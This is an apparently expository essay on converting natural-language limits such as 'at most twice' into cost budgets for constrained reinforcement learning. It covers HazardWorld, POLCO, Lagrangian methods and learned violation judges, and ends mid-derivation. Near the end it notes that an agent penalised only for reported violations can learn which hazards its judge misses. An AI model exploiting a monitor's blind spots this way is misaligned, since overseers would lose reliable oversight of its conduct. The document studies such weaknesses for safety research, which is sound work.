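# Turning quantity words in natural-language limits into enforceable cost budgets

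## What a limit in words leaves to be settled

People often limit AI systems in ordinary words, such as by telling a household robot to enter the nursery at most once a day, or a research assistant to contact outside experts only rarely. To enforce such a limit, software needs a number, a rule for what adds to the count, and a period to count over. Turning the phrase into a number is a problem for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. It is also a problem about language, because speakers leave a good deal unsaid even when they name a figure.

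In a small grid game, an agent earns points by picking up a ball, a box and a key. Some squares hold lava, and a person tells the agent, "you may walk on lava at most twice." Yang, Hu and colleagues (2020) built a game of this kind for *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, and believed it was the first benchmark with limits stated in words. To enforce the lava limit, a program would need answers to six questions. The wording settles about two of them, though few listeners would ask the speaker to clarify it.

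### Six things to settle

A limit in words can leave open what counts as one event. Suppose an agent with a limit of two on lava crosses a strip of lava three squares wide, walks over some grass, and comes back across a strip two squares wide. It has entered lava twice and taken five steps on it. If entries count, it has reached its limit but not broken it. If steps count, it broke the limit on the third square of the first strip. Yang and colleagues charge for every step onto a marked square, but the crowd workers who wrote their sentences did not all write as if that were the rule. One wrote that water "should only be stepped on" a maximum of five times, which fits the rule. Another wrote "You can get in lava, but only once", which most readers would take as permission to wade across a whole pool, even though the same rule applies.

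A limit in words can also leave open whether failed attempts count. Anthropic's *Web search tool* documentation describes a setting, max_uses, that caps the number of web searches its model Claude can make. A failed search counts against the cap, but Anthropic does not bill for it.

The lava sentence supplies a number, but whether a limit includes its number depends on the wording. "At most twice" includes two, and "less than twice" does not. People easily mix up the two forms. Yang and colleagues write that the agent should keep its cost "below" a threshold, but their formula uses ≤. The difference matters little with a budget of 500. With a budget of two, the strict reading halves the allowance, and with a budget of zero, the agent would have to take a negative number of steps. W3C's *ODRL Vocabulary & Expression 2.2* (2018), a web standard for writing machine-readable permissions, has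 separate operators for "less than" and "less than or equal to", so whoever writes the rule has to choose.

A limit also needs a counting window, the period over which occurrences add up. "Twice" could mean twice ever, twice a day or twice on this trip. In the grid game the obvious window is one run of the game, but a robot that works in the same kitchen for years has no such runs. Even a product with an explicit cap needs to define the window carefully. Anthropic now defines max_uses as a limit on searches in a turn, which can span several requests to its servers. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Web search tool* described the setting as a limit "per request". With a cap of five, the older wording would permit fifteen searches in a turn that spans three requests, while the newer wording permits five.

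The lava limit leaves open whether two agents sharing the board get two steps each or two between them. In an example in W3C's *ODRL Information Model 2.2* (2018), a publisher grants a team the use of an e-book, and under the standard each member of the team then holds that permission. Read the same way, the lava limit would give a team of five ten steps. Delegation complicates this further, because Claude can search directly or write and run code that does the searching. Anthropic carries the search count forward from earlier requests in a turn, but leaves out the searches that Claude ran from code.

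Someone must still decide what happens when the budget runs out. Anthropic's interface returns an error in place of search results when Claude exceeds the cap with a direct search, but ends the whole code run with an error when the extra search comes from code. W3C's standard also provides for a "remedy", a duty that falls on a party who has violated a prohibition, so it allows for violations that were not prevented. Blocking the next occurrence is not always a good response. If an agent has just taken its second step on lava and every neighbouring square is also lava, a program that blocks the third step leaves the agent standing on lava.

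The instruction "walk on lava only rarely" leaves all the earlier questions open and also gives no number. A constraint in the W3C standard compares a quantity with a value, and "rarely" doesn't supply one. It may not even describe a count, since a speaker could mean a small share of all steps, say one in fifty, in which case the permitted total grows with the length of the trip. The speaker may also never have had a number in mind. Yang and colleagues know the correct number for every budget sentence they collected, because they gave each worker a number from 0 to 5 and asked for a sentence that would convey it to another person.

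### The limit as a cost budget

Once somebody has made these choices, there is a standard mathematical form for the result: the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It models decisions one step at a time. At step $t$ the agent is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward $r_t$, and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A policy, written $\pi$, is the agent's rule for choosing: it gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one run from start to finish. What makes the process "constrained" is a second number at every step, the cost $c_t$. In the lava game, with steps as the event, $c_t$ is 1 when the agent steps onto lava and 0 otherwise. The budget $h$, which many papers write as $d$ and some call the threshold, is the largest total cost the limit permits, here 2. The agent's problem is then

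$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} c_t\Big] \le h .$$

The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward among those whose expected total cost stays within the budget. Most of the choices about the lava sentence can be expressed in this formula. The definition of $c_t$ fixes the event and whose actions count, the range of the sum fixes the window, and the ≤ sign fixes the boundary. The formula has no term for what to do on the third attempt.

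The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over many episodes, so the constraint limits the mean, not each run. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) notes that such a constraint does not directly express compliance on an individual request.

Discounting causes a less visible problem. Many papers multiply the cost at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that this penalises later violations less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a step onto lava at $t = 100$ costs about 0.37. Five consecutive steps starting then cost about 1.8 in total, which is within a budget of two, although someone who says "at most twice" would not mean to allow five. Yang and colleagues include a discount in their general formula but set it to 1 for costs in their experiments, which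 restores the plain count.

The usual reference for the framework is Eitan Altman's 1999 book, *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* (Altman, 1998) had already studied the Lagrangian approach, which remains a common way to train an agent under a budget.

That approach turns the limit into a price. The algorithm keeps a number $\lambda \ge 0$, the Lagrange multiplier, and trains the agent on reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, so that each step on lava now costs the agent $\lambda$ points. At intervals it compares the agent's average total cost, $\hat{J}_C$, with the budget and moves the price by a small multiple $\eta$ of the difference:

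$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{J}_C - h)\big).$$

If the agent averages five steps on lava against a budget of two, the multiplier $\lambda$, which is the penalty for each step on lava, goes up. If it averages one, $\lambda$ comes down and lava becomes more attractive again. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) describes a simple version, which raises $\lambda$ after an episode that breaks the limit and lowers it otherwise. Suppose a ball worth 1 point lies behind two squares of lava. The ball is worth fetching as long as $\lambda$ is under 0.5, while a key worth 3 points behind the same two squares is worth fetching until $\lambda$ reaches 1.5. As $\lambda$ rises, the agent first gives up the crossings that earn the least per step on lava, and if all goes well $\lambda$ settles where the average number of steps on lava meets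 the budget. At that point, $\lambda$ is the reward the agent would gain from one more unit of budget.

### Misreading, miscounting and exceeding

Suppose an agent is told to step on lava "at most twice" and an observer sees it do so three times. At least three things could have gone wrong. The agent, or the software around it, may have taken the budget to be three. It may have had the right budget but recorded only two of the steps, perhaps because it did not recognise one of the squares as lava. Or it may have had the right budget, recorded every step, and gone over anyway. Misreading, miscounting and exceeding look the same to the observer but need different repairs. For example, improving how the agent interprets English would not help it distinguish lava from red carpet.

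The system that Yang and colleagues trained shows the separation clearly because it has a different part for each job. Within their constraint interpreter, the trained model that processes the text, one part predicts the budget and another predicts which visible squares the limit covers. The system keeps its running count by comparing those squares with the agent's position, and a separate policy network chooses the moves. An error in the predicted budget is a misreading, while a lava square missing from the predicted map leads to a miscount. If the interpreter marks water when the speaker said lava, the count will also be wrong, but this error belongs with misreading because the system misinterpreted the sentence and applied the speaker's budget to the wrong squares.

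Their main measure of violations, the average cost in excess of the true budget, combines all of these. In one set of tests, they gave the policy the true budget and the true map. This removes the interpreter's errors, so any remaining excess comes from the policy exceeding its budget. The complete system's excess cost in these tests was close to zero.

A system can still miscount after translating the limit perfectly. Gao and colleagues make this point about temporal logic, a formal language for rules about order and time. A computer can verify exactly that a plan satisfies a formula, but the verification relies on the system's judgment of whether the events named in the formula have occurred, and that judgment can be wrong.

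An agent can exceed a limit even when no language is involved. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, tested five standard algorithms on a simulated navigation task with a cost budget of 25 per episode. The budget was given as a number and the simulator reported the cost, so the algorithms could not misread the limit or miscount the cost. After training, four of the five averaged between 47 and 55, roughly double the budget. The fifth averaged 19, but its return was only 2.9, compared with about 25 for the best three, because it had mostly stopped doing the task.

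The multiplier causes part of the trouble. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, showed that the usual update responds to the accumulated sum of past violations, so cost tends to overshoot the limit and oscillate around it during training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns for the same reason against confusing these methods with a hard safety filter. Overshoot during training does not fully explain why some agents are still at double the budget when training ends. Tetteh and Fleming add that, when the method uses neural networks, it is not guaranteed to keep cost within the limit even on average.

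### Four views and what divides them

There are four main ways to get from the phrase to the budget. One is to train a constraint interpreter to predict the number from the sentence, as Yang and colleagues did. Another is to have a learned judge decide from the agent's behaviour whether it kept to the limit, without stating a number. Some researchers would rather translate the phrase into a formula or short program that ordinary software can check step by step. Others would keep several possible budgets and ask the speaker when the difference matters.

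These views differ on four questions. How accurately do models interpret an exact limit such as "at most twice", and do they keep to it throughout a long task? Do vague words such as "rarely" and "a few" correspond to numbers stable enough to predict? Is a limit on average cost the same as the limit the speaker set? And how much harm results when the system keeps to a budget the speaker never meant?

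## The case for training a model to predict the number

Safe reinforcement learning algorithms can train an agent under a budget if someone supplies the budget as a number and writes the code that calculates the cost. Few people who want to limit a household robot could write that code. Yang and colleagues proposed training a model to do this part, so that people can state limits in English and the algorithm still receives numbers. One of their examples is the rule "Do not visit the lava before visiting the water," which an engineer would write as a logical condition on the states visited so far.

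Yang and colleagues also argue for keeping the constraint interpreter separate from the policy. If the robot gets a new job with new objects to fetch, "at most twice" keeps its meaning, so an interpreter trained on the old job can compute the costs on the new one, and nobody has to write a new cost function. They tested this in the 2021 revision of their paper by training the agent further on new rewards, without any penalty signal from the game. It exceeded its limits by less than the comparison agents did. The interpreter can also handle several limits at once by adding up its maps of forbidden squares, whereas older algorithms need a new round of training for each combination.

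A person can also check a predicted number. If someone says "at most twice" and the interpreter outputs 4, anybody who prints the output will see the mistake before the agent moves. An agent that goes straight from words to actions produces no number to check.

### The sentences

The benchmark is called HazardWorld, and the agent is called POLCO, short for Policy Optimization with Language Constraints. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, wrote the sentences. Each worker who wrote a budget limit saw the number to convey and an example wording, which expressed the number 3 as "three times, at most". An undergraduate then removed texts that were off topic, such as "asdf", or that did not clearly describe what to avoid.

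That left 984 texts for the grid game, with an average length of about nine words. Of these, 432 state a budget. Another 262 state a minimum distance, such as "Always stay 1 step away from lava", and 290 state a rule about order. Yang and colleagues used 787 texts for training and kept 197 for testing. Since they split each type in the same proportion, the test set has only about 86 budget texts.

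### From sentence to number

The agent sees a window of seven by seven squares on a board of thirteen by thirteen. One network in the interpreter takes this window together with the sentence, and gives each of the 49 squares a probability that the limit covers it. For the lava sentence, a perfect output would be 1 on every lava square and 0 everywhere else. A second network reads only the sentence, one word at a time, and outputs a single real number $\hat{h}$, the predicted budget. Training adjusts this network to make the mean squared error small:

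$$\mathbb{E}\big[(h - \hat{h})^2\big],$$

where $h$ is the number the worker saw. If the true budget is 2, a prediction of 3.5 and a prediction of 0.5 both score 2.25, even though one loosens the limit and the other tightens it, and the harms may be very different.

To train the interpreter, Yang and colleagues let an agent wander at random for 5,000 runs of 200 steps, or one million steps in total. Training the policy took about 25 million steps. In each update, the algorithm first changes the policy to collect more reward, then moves it to the nearest policy whose cost, averaged over many runs, is within the budget.

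The system also gives the policy the remaining budget through another map, the budget mask, in which every forbidden square holds the cost so far minus the predicted budget. With a budget of 2, the lava squares hold −2 at the start, −1 after one step on lava, 0 after two and +1 after three. The policy also receives the predicted budget separately, because Yang and colleagues found that the layers that process the map could weaken the signal.

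### Rounding down

In the 2021 revision, the system rounds the separate copy of the budget down to a whole number before the policy receives it. If the limit is "at most twice", a prediction of 2.1 correctly becomes 2, but a prediction of 1.9 becomes 1, and the agent loses a step that the speaker allowed. Squared error scores the two predictions as equally good because both are off by 0.1. The effect is worse with a smaller budget. If the interpreter outputs 0.9 for "You can get in lava, but only once", rounding down gives a budget of 0 and bans the one step that the sentence permits.

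Rounding down could often lose the agent a step. When the correct limit is 2, squared error trains the network to predict exactly 2, which is the lowest value that rounds down to 2. A prediction can be almost a whole step too high without changing the limit, but any prediction below 2 loses the agent a step. If errors fall evenly on both sides, the agent will lose a step on about half of the sentences that permit any. Rounding to the nearest whole number would put the target in the middle of its range, from 1.5 to 2.5, so an error of 0.4 in either direction would do no harm.

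Rounding down gives a safety margin whose size depends on whether the network predicted too high or too low for a given sentence. It turns a prediction of 2.9 into 2, where rounding to the nearest whole number would give 3. One can defend this as cautious, since with real lava most people would rather lose a step than gain one, but a designer who wants a margin can choose its size deliberately.

The formula for the budget mask uses the unrounded prediction, so the policy can receive two conflicting budgets. If the prediction is 1.9, the separate input is 1. One step on lava uses up that budget, but the mask is then −0.9, as if nearly a full step remained. During training, a policy might learn to treat 1 as 2 if the input for "twice" were always 1, but it could not if one way of saying "twice" gave a prediction of 1.9 and another gave 2.1. Yang and colleagues do not report which input the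 policy follows when the two conflict.

### What the tests measured

On sentences that POLCO had not seen in training, the 2020 version of the paper gives an average excess over the true budget of 1.9 steps with a budget of 0, 0.3 with a budget of 2, and −1.1 with a budget of 4. Adding the budget back gives the number of steps the agent actually took, which is easier to interpret:

| Average steps on forbidden squares | Budget 0 | Budget 2 | Budget 4 |
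|---|---|---|---|
| Random movement | 17.8 | 17.8 | 17.8 |
| Single network for sentence and board | 4.0 | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| POLCO, predicted budget and map | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| POLCO, true budget and map | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| POLCO, true budget and map, no budget mask | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.4 |

The second row is the best evidence for this view. That agent had the same training algorithm as POLCO but no separate interpreter, and it took about four steps on forbidden squares no matter how many the sentence allowed. It seems to have learned that these squares are bad, but not how many steps on them it was allowed. It also collected only about 0.5 of a possible 6 points, compared with POLCO's 5. Extracting the number from the sentence produced an agent that did the task and responded to the limit.

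However, changing the budget did not change the agents' behavior very much. They averaged 1.9 steps on lava with a budget of zero and 2.9 with a budget of four. Using less than the full budget of four is not a problem, since an agent may not need all of it. The result for a budget of zero is worse, because those agents had been told not to touch the lava at all.

The fourth row comes from an ablation, a test that removes or replaces parts of a system to see what each contributes. In this test, the agent was given the true budget and map. Comparing the result with the row above gives a rough idea of how much misreading matters, though it cannot show how often POLCO misreads a limit. At a budget of zero, the agent still took 1.5 steps on forbidden squares. Since it had nothing to misread, most of the excess came from the policy, and better reading would not have removed it. Yang and colleagues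 describe the excess in this test as almost zero, which is fair for a budget of two but hard to accept for a budget of zero. They give no error bars, so differences of a few tenths of a step may be noise.

Without the budget mask, the agent took between 2.2 and 2.4 steps at every budget. It still had the correct budget as a separate input but hardly used it. Subtracting the count so far and putting the result on the map made the difference. So even a perfect reading of the sentence may have little effect on an agent that gets the number and has to work out how much is left.

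On a new board that contained only lava, POLCO went over every budget. It averaged 2.9 steps on lava with a budget of zero, 4.1 with a budget of two and 5.8 with a budget of four. The comparison agents either did much worse or, in one case, stayed off the lava and collected less than half as much reward.

The measure does not penalize a budget that is set too low, which matters for the rounding. If the interpreter takes a budget of four to be three, the agent takes fewer steps on lava, the excess falls, and the score improves. The 2021 revision counts any negative excess as zero, which hides the mistake altogether. When POLCO interprets a limit too strictly, the error can show up only as lost reward, which is hard to distinguish from reward lost because the agent is bad at fetching keys.

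### How often the predicted budget is wrong

The 2020 version reports a mean squared error of 0.21 for the predicted budget on unseen budget sentences, a figure the 2021 revision leaves out. A simpler baseline, which counts how often each word goes with each answer in the training texts, had an error of 0.74. If the six budgets were equally common, guessing 2.5 every time would give an error of about 2.9, so the network had clearly learned to extract most of the budget information in the sentences.

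But the 0.21 figure does not show how often the interpreter was wrong. It could have been off by exactly one on 21 sentences in 100 and perfect on the rest, or off by about 0.46 on every sentence, too high on half and too low on the other half. In the second case, rounding to the nearest whole number would give the right budget every time, while rounding down would give the wrong one half the time. Yang and colleagues do not report how often POLCO ended up with the right budget, which a person relying on it would want to know.

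An attempt to reproduce the interpreter does not settle the matter. The *SRL NLC Report*, an undated and unsigned student project, replaced the original language network with a Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and reached an accuracy of "about 91%". It is unclear whether this figure is for the budget or the map. The project also generated its sentences from a fixed stock of phrases, so they are easier to interpret than sentences people write.

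### Objections and replies

The most serious objection is that workers wrote every budget sentence to express a small whole number they had been given. A worker who wants to tell a friend the number 3 has no reason to write "rarely". If one had written it anyway, the undergraduate might well have removed it as unclear. The results are therefore not evidence about vague quantity words or large numbers.

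Large numbers look like the easier of the two to fix, since one could show workers a budget of 300 and collect more sentences. Squared error would cause some trouble, because being off by ten on a budget of 300 adds as much to the training error as being off by one on a hundred different sentences. The network would therefore improve on large budgets at the expense of small ones, where a single step matters most. Predicting the logarithm of the budget plus one would help (the one is added because zero has no logarithm).

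More data would not fix vague words in the same way. To train on "rarely", someone would have to ask people what number they take it to mean. People will give different answers, and a network trained on squared error will learn their average. If half mean one and half mean five, the network will learn to predict three, which nobody meant. The network could instead output a range of numbers with a probability for each. That seems to me to fix the problem, but it gives up the single predicted budget that this view started from.

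Exact limits raise the opposite doubt, that a trained network may be unnecessary. Most of the sentences contain their number, as in "Four is the most number of times you can touch water". A short program with a list of number words might find most of the budgets without any training, and it would never output 1.9. Yang and colleagues did not compare POLCO with such a program. However, one of their examples is "Touch water fewer than once", where the number in the sentence is one but the budget is zero. A program that only looks for number words would get this wrong, and people phrase comparisons in many ways.

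Another problem is that someone has to sort the sentences by type of limit. One worker wrote that the agent should avoid lava "since you can only walk on it once". Yang and colleagues list this as a rule about order, in which the budget is always zero and a first event makes some type of square forbidden. They list "You can get in lava, but only once" as a budget limit. Both labels permit exactly one step, so the choice does no harm here. But the two forms agree only for a limit of one, because a rule that takes effect at the first touch cannot express "twice". Each type of limit also has its own interpreter. In the experiments, the type was known from the task the worker had been given, but a person talking to a robot will not say which type of limit they are about to give.

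The benchmark's code had faults too. Cui, Killian and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *Behavior Cue Reasoning*, adapted HazardWorld for agents built on language models and found three:

- Some of the random choices ignored the seed, the number that is supposed to make a scenario repeatable, so the same seed could produce different limits and hazards.
- In one kind of rule about order, the limit never switched off when it should have.
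- For minimum distances, the game recorded a violation only when the agent stepped onto the hazard itself, so "stay two squares away" and "stay one square away" worked identically.

Cui and colleagues advise caution with earlier results on the affected rules about order. The budget results are probably more reliable, because only the seeding fault affects them, and the random differences it causes should mostly average out over the 5,000 sentence-board pairs in each test.

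### Whether this line continued

HazardWorld is still in use, but few later systems seem to train a separate model to predict the budget. The version by Cui and colleagues includes budgets of 1, 3, 5 and 6, and gives the limit to a language model as text, with no separate network to predict the number. Other successors still learn from text but predict something different. *From Text to Trajectory* (2024) trains a model on written limits paired with records of behaviour, and predicts the cost of the whole episode and of each step. Chua, Wang and Yao (2025), in *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, turn a written rule into a cost function but take the budget as given.

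Research on training algorithms has moved towards agents that can work under many different budgets. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) and *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both make the agent's behaviour depend on a numerical budget, but neither gets that number from a sentence. If an agent accepts any budget at run time, a model that turns sentences into numbers could supply the budget without retraining the agent.

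Similar systems exist in vehicle control, but they use a general language model instead of a trained predictor. In *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Systems with On-Board Deployed Large Language Models* (2025), a language model reads an instruction and sets the parameters of a conventional controller, which then keeps the car within its constraints. *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (2025) uses a language model to turn a driver's stated preference into several numbers, including the largest error the car may make in following its lane. The prompt instructs the model to choose a larger tolerance for a more aggressive style and a smaller one for a more careful style, and to change the tolerance only if the user gives an explicit cue.

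These numbers are tolerances rather than counts of events, so they are similar to cost budgets but not the same. They still show how a system can accept words that contain no number. The lane tolerance must be 3, 5 or 10, which rules out the equivalent of 1.9, but an engineer had to choose every possible value before the driver said anything. Such systems remain uncommon. *From Words to Safety* (2025), which turns spoken limits on robot navigation into fixed templates, counts only "a handful of works" that derive explicit safety constraints from language.

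## The case for a learned judge that states no number

A person who hears "at most twice" and watches the robot can say whether it broke the limit without producing a figure like 1.9. Several research groups have similarly trained models that take the text of the limit and a description of what the agent did, and output a signal when the two conflict. As with POLCO, nobody has to write a cost function for each new limit, but here the system doesn't have to predict the budget.

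The case for a learned judge is clearest when a limit is broad. To write a cost function for "keep away from anything that could damage you", an engineer would have to list every harmful object in advance, and the function would assign no cost to touching an object missing from the list. Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models*, gave this as a reason to use language models, which have already learned much about what words refer to.

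### Judging one moment at a time

In the system that Lou and colleagues built, the language model GPT-3.5 first rewrites the limit as a short, plain sentence. A set of templates turns the agent's current situation into another sentence, for instance one stating that the agent is on lava. A smaller language model then converts each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The system measures how close the two lists are by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The predicted cost at step $t$ is

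$$\hat{c}_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the similarity is above } T, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where the researchers set the threshold $T$ to 0.4 for a version of the lava game and 0.55 for a simulated robot. The training algorithm then uses $\hat{c}_t$ in place of the true cost.

High similarity means that two sentences concern the same thing, but not necessarily that one describes a violation of the other. "Never walk on lava" and "you may walk on lava" are both close in subject to "the agent is on lava". Treating high similarity as a violation works for a flat ban, because every step on lava is a violation, and the limits in these experiments were all flat bans.

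The method cannot use the word "twice". It compares the limit only with a description of the present moment, and that description is the same for the agent's first, second and third steps on lava. At best the judge assigns each step a cost of 1, and the 2 would have to be set in the cost budget, which Lou and colleagues treat as a setting of the training algorithm. An engineer therefore still has to choose how much cost to allow, although the sentence determines what incurs a cost.

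On a grid with scattered hazards, the judge caught 98.0% of the true violations (its recall), and 89.8% of its alarms were correct (its precision). These results required extra training of the embedding model, so that limits banning the same thing got similar embeddings. Without that training, recall was 86.6%. On a harder board, where a single winding path runs through a field of lava, rewriting the limit reduced violations from 6.8 to 3.2 per episode. The limits were flat bans, so agents that broke them 3.2 times per episode were still far from complying.

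Lou and colleagues also tried asking a language model whether the agent had violated the limit. GPT-3.5 did worst of all the methods, and GPT-4 did better but not as well as the embeddings. Both models are far behind current ones, so the comparison is weak evidence against asking a current model directly.

### Judging a whole episode

*From Text to Trajectory* does state numbers in its limits. They include "Do not cross lava more than five times", rules about order and distance, and small arithmetic problems in which the agent has 20 health points and loses 3 or 2 depending on the kind of ground. A single moment is not enough to judge whether the agent has broken these limits, so the system processes the trajectory, which is everything the agent has observed and done so far.

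One network embeds the trajectory, and a language model embeds the limit. Training raises the similarity between a limit and the trajectories that break it, and lowers it for other pairs. Another training term keeps the similarity low at every step before the violation and high at the step where it happens. For the limit of five crossings, the similarity should therefore jump at the sixth crossing. When the similarity passes a threshold, the system assigns a cost of 1.

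Each episode ends at the first violation, so its true cost is either 0 or 1, and the budget now caps the share of episodes in which the agent breaks the limit. If the speaker allows five lava crossings, a budget of 0.05 would let the agent make a sixth in one episode out of twenty. Somebody other than the speaker has to choose the 0.05.

A signal that arrives only at the sixth crossing gives the agent little to learn from, because the first five crossings contributed to the violation but had no cost. The system therefore also predicts a cost for each step before the violation. It predicts a total cost from the text of the limit, and training pushes the step costs to add up to that total. In one example, with a limit of eight steps on lava, the predicted cost is highest on the eighth step. The agent is penalized most for a step that the speaker allowed, which may make it safer but also discourages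 it from using its full allowance.

With a standard Lagrangian algorithm on the grid, agents trained on these predicted costs broke their limits in 28% of episodes. The rate was 61% for agents trained on the true violation signal and 88% for agents that ignored the limits. The blame assignment explains most of the predicted signal's advantage over the true one. Without it, the violation rate rises to 56%. The result is good evidence for early warnings, but it doesn't show that a learned judge is better than an exact count, because an engineer could add early warnings to an exact count too, as POLCO's map of the remaining budget does.

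The judge's recall was 98% and its precision 81%, so roughly one alarm in five was false. These figures pool all four types of limit, so they do not measure how often the judge confuses a fifth crossing with a sixth. A numeric limit depends on that distinction. Accuracy also fell slightly on the longest trajectories, where the network had trouble capturing the whole record.

The researchers' training data weakens the claim that nobody has to write a cost function. They let an agent wander at random and wrote a program that analysed each trajectory and described it using templates. To match a trajectory with "no more than five times", such a program has to count the crossings, so somebody wrote the counting code and the judge learned to imitate it. A learned judge is useful only where it goes beyond that code, by handling new wordings or new surroundings. There is some evidence that it can,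 since a judge trained on the grid kept violations low in a different lava game without retraining.

### Several agents and stranger sentences

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, extended the moment-by-moment approach to teams of agents. Their system, SMALL, also embeds the limit and a description of each agent's situation, but adds a second check. A small language model answers yes or no to the question of whether the agent has violated the limit. The cost for agent $i$ at step $t$ is

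$$\hat{c}^{\,i}_t = v^i_t \cdot \max(0, s^i_t),$$

where $v^i_t$ is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and $s^i_t$ is a score based on the similarity. A situation costs something only if the language model flags it and it is also close in meaning to the limit.

The user sets the budget, but one event no longer counts as one unit. If flagged steps on lava typically score 0.6, three of them add up to 1.8, so a user who enters a budget of 2 to mean "twice" has allowed three. Rewording the same limit could change the similarity, and so the number of permitted steps.

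To test SMALL, Wang and colleagues built LaMaSafe, a benchmark with a grid game, simulated robots and a motorway where five self-driving cars must follow rules from the UK's Highway Code. In one robot task, SMALL cut the average violation cost from 22.4 to 5.8, while reward fell only from 12.5 to 11.6. Removing the yes-or-no check cut the cost slightly further, to 4.8, but reward dropped to 5.1, because agents were penalized for situations that resembled the limit without violating it.

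An earlier version, *Safe Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (2024), prints the limits in full, 83 for the grid and 86 for the robots. None permits a specific number of violations. The language model is also asked only about the agent's current situation, so it could not distinguish a second step on lava from a third. But 36 of the robot limits are metaphors, such as "Keep away from the mirrors of the heavens" and "Stay away from the tears of the sky". These best illustrate what a learned judge might offer, because an engineer would have to work out what they refer to before turning them into code.

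The grid and robot tasks are a weaker test than they seem, because a judge that ignored the wording and always flagged water or blue circles would do just as well. All 83 grid limits ban water and allow lava and grass, and the robot tasks always ban blue circles. Both sets also ban collisions. In the 2026 version, Wang and colleagues replaced the limit's embedding with random numbers, and the cost rose to 34.5. This shows that the system needs a meaningful embedding, but not that it can distinguish one limit from another. The motorway rules, added in the 2026 version, do differ from each other, and SMALL reduced violations of all of them.

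### How a judge miscounts

A judge that interprets "at most twice" correctly must still recognise each step on lava. Suppose an external counter adds up the judge's reports and keeps the agent off lava after the second one, and the agent crosses lava whenever it gains by doing so. If the judge misses 30% of lava steps, independently of one another, the agent will take $2/0.7 \approx 2.9$ lava steps on average by the second report. It stays within the limit only if the judge catches both of the first two steps, which has a probability of $0.7^2 = 0.49$. The agent therefore exceeds the limit in 51% of episodes and takes five or more lava steps in about 8%.

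The same calculation works for other miss rates. The first two rows below use the recall that Lou and colleagues measured with and without the extra training of their embedding model:

| Lava steps missed | Average steps before the second report | Chance of exceeding two steps | Chance if the agent must stop at the first report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.0 | 4% | 0.04% |
| 13.4% | 2.3 | 25% | 1.8% |
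| 30% | 2.9 | 51% | 9% |

Even at 86.6% recall, missed events would break a limit of two in a quarter of episodes, because one missed event is a large part of a small budget.

False alarms cause the opposite problem. If the judge wrongly reports lava on 1% of safe steps, an episode of 200 safe steps will average two false reports. An agent that never touches lava would still have about a 60% chance of losing its whole budget before the episode ends. If its only route to the key then crosses one square of lava, the counter will block a step that the speaker allowed.

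A judge's precision measured on badly behaved agents will be too high for well-behaved ones. Suppose a judge misses 30% of lava steps and gives false alarms on 1% of safe ones. Early in training, an agent might spend 20 of its 200 steps per episode on lava. The judge would report 14 of these and add about 2 false alarms, for a precision of 89%. Once the agent has learned to take only one lava step per episode, the same judge would give on average 0.7 correct reports and 2 false ones, for a precision of 26%.

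The assumption that errors are independent may also not hold. A judge that fails to recognise dark lava will probably miss every step on it. If it misses all the lava in 30% of episodes and none in the rest, the agent exceeds its limit in at most 30% of episodes, which is better than 51%, but in those episodes nothing limits how much lava it crosses. Training can make this worse, because the agent is penalised only for the lava that the judge reports and so gains by learning which lava goes unreported.

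The published results contain hints of both kinds of error. Lou and colleagues found that their agents sometimes broke limits less often than agents trained on the true cost, and suggested that false alarms had made their agents cautious. Agents trained with the 2024 version of SMALL also sometimes did better than agents trained on the true cost. The researchers suspected that the judge had let some risky moves pass, but neither group tested its explanation.

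### Measuring and correcting the judge

Defenders of this view can reply that one can measure a judge's error rate and allow for it. This requires comparing the judge's output with labelled events, because an agent's violations can fall for reasons unrelated to the judge's accuracy. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, used a model called CLIP to score how well a driving agent's camera image matched sentences such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". In the hardest of three traffic settings, adding these scores to the training cut the share of episodes with catastrophic cost from 31.6% to 19.4%. In the easiest, the share rose from 14.0% to 32.7%. In a separate racing task, the researchers checked up to 40 steps before each collision and found no rise in the scores. Some of the improvement in the hardest setting may have come from driving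 less, since 28.6% of the episodes had no cost and very little reward, compared with 5.2% without the scores.

In *Safety as a Budget*, Han (2026) worked out how a judge's error affects a budget and how to correct for it. Han trained a model to answer questions about images under two budgets, which allowed it to help with at most 10% of harmful requests and refuse at most 10% of harmless ones. A second model, the scorer, estimated the probability that each answer was harmful or was a refusal. Han chose the 10% limits directly instead of interpreting a sentence, but the same reasoning applies to any judge whose reports are used to update a Lagrange multiplier.

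Call the budget $\varepsilon$ and the scorer's bias $b$, meaning its average minus the true rate. The multiplier settles when the scorer's average, rather than the true rate, equals $\varepsilon$, and at that point

$$\text{true rate} = \varepsilon - b .$$

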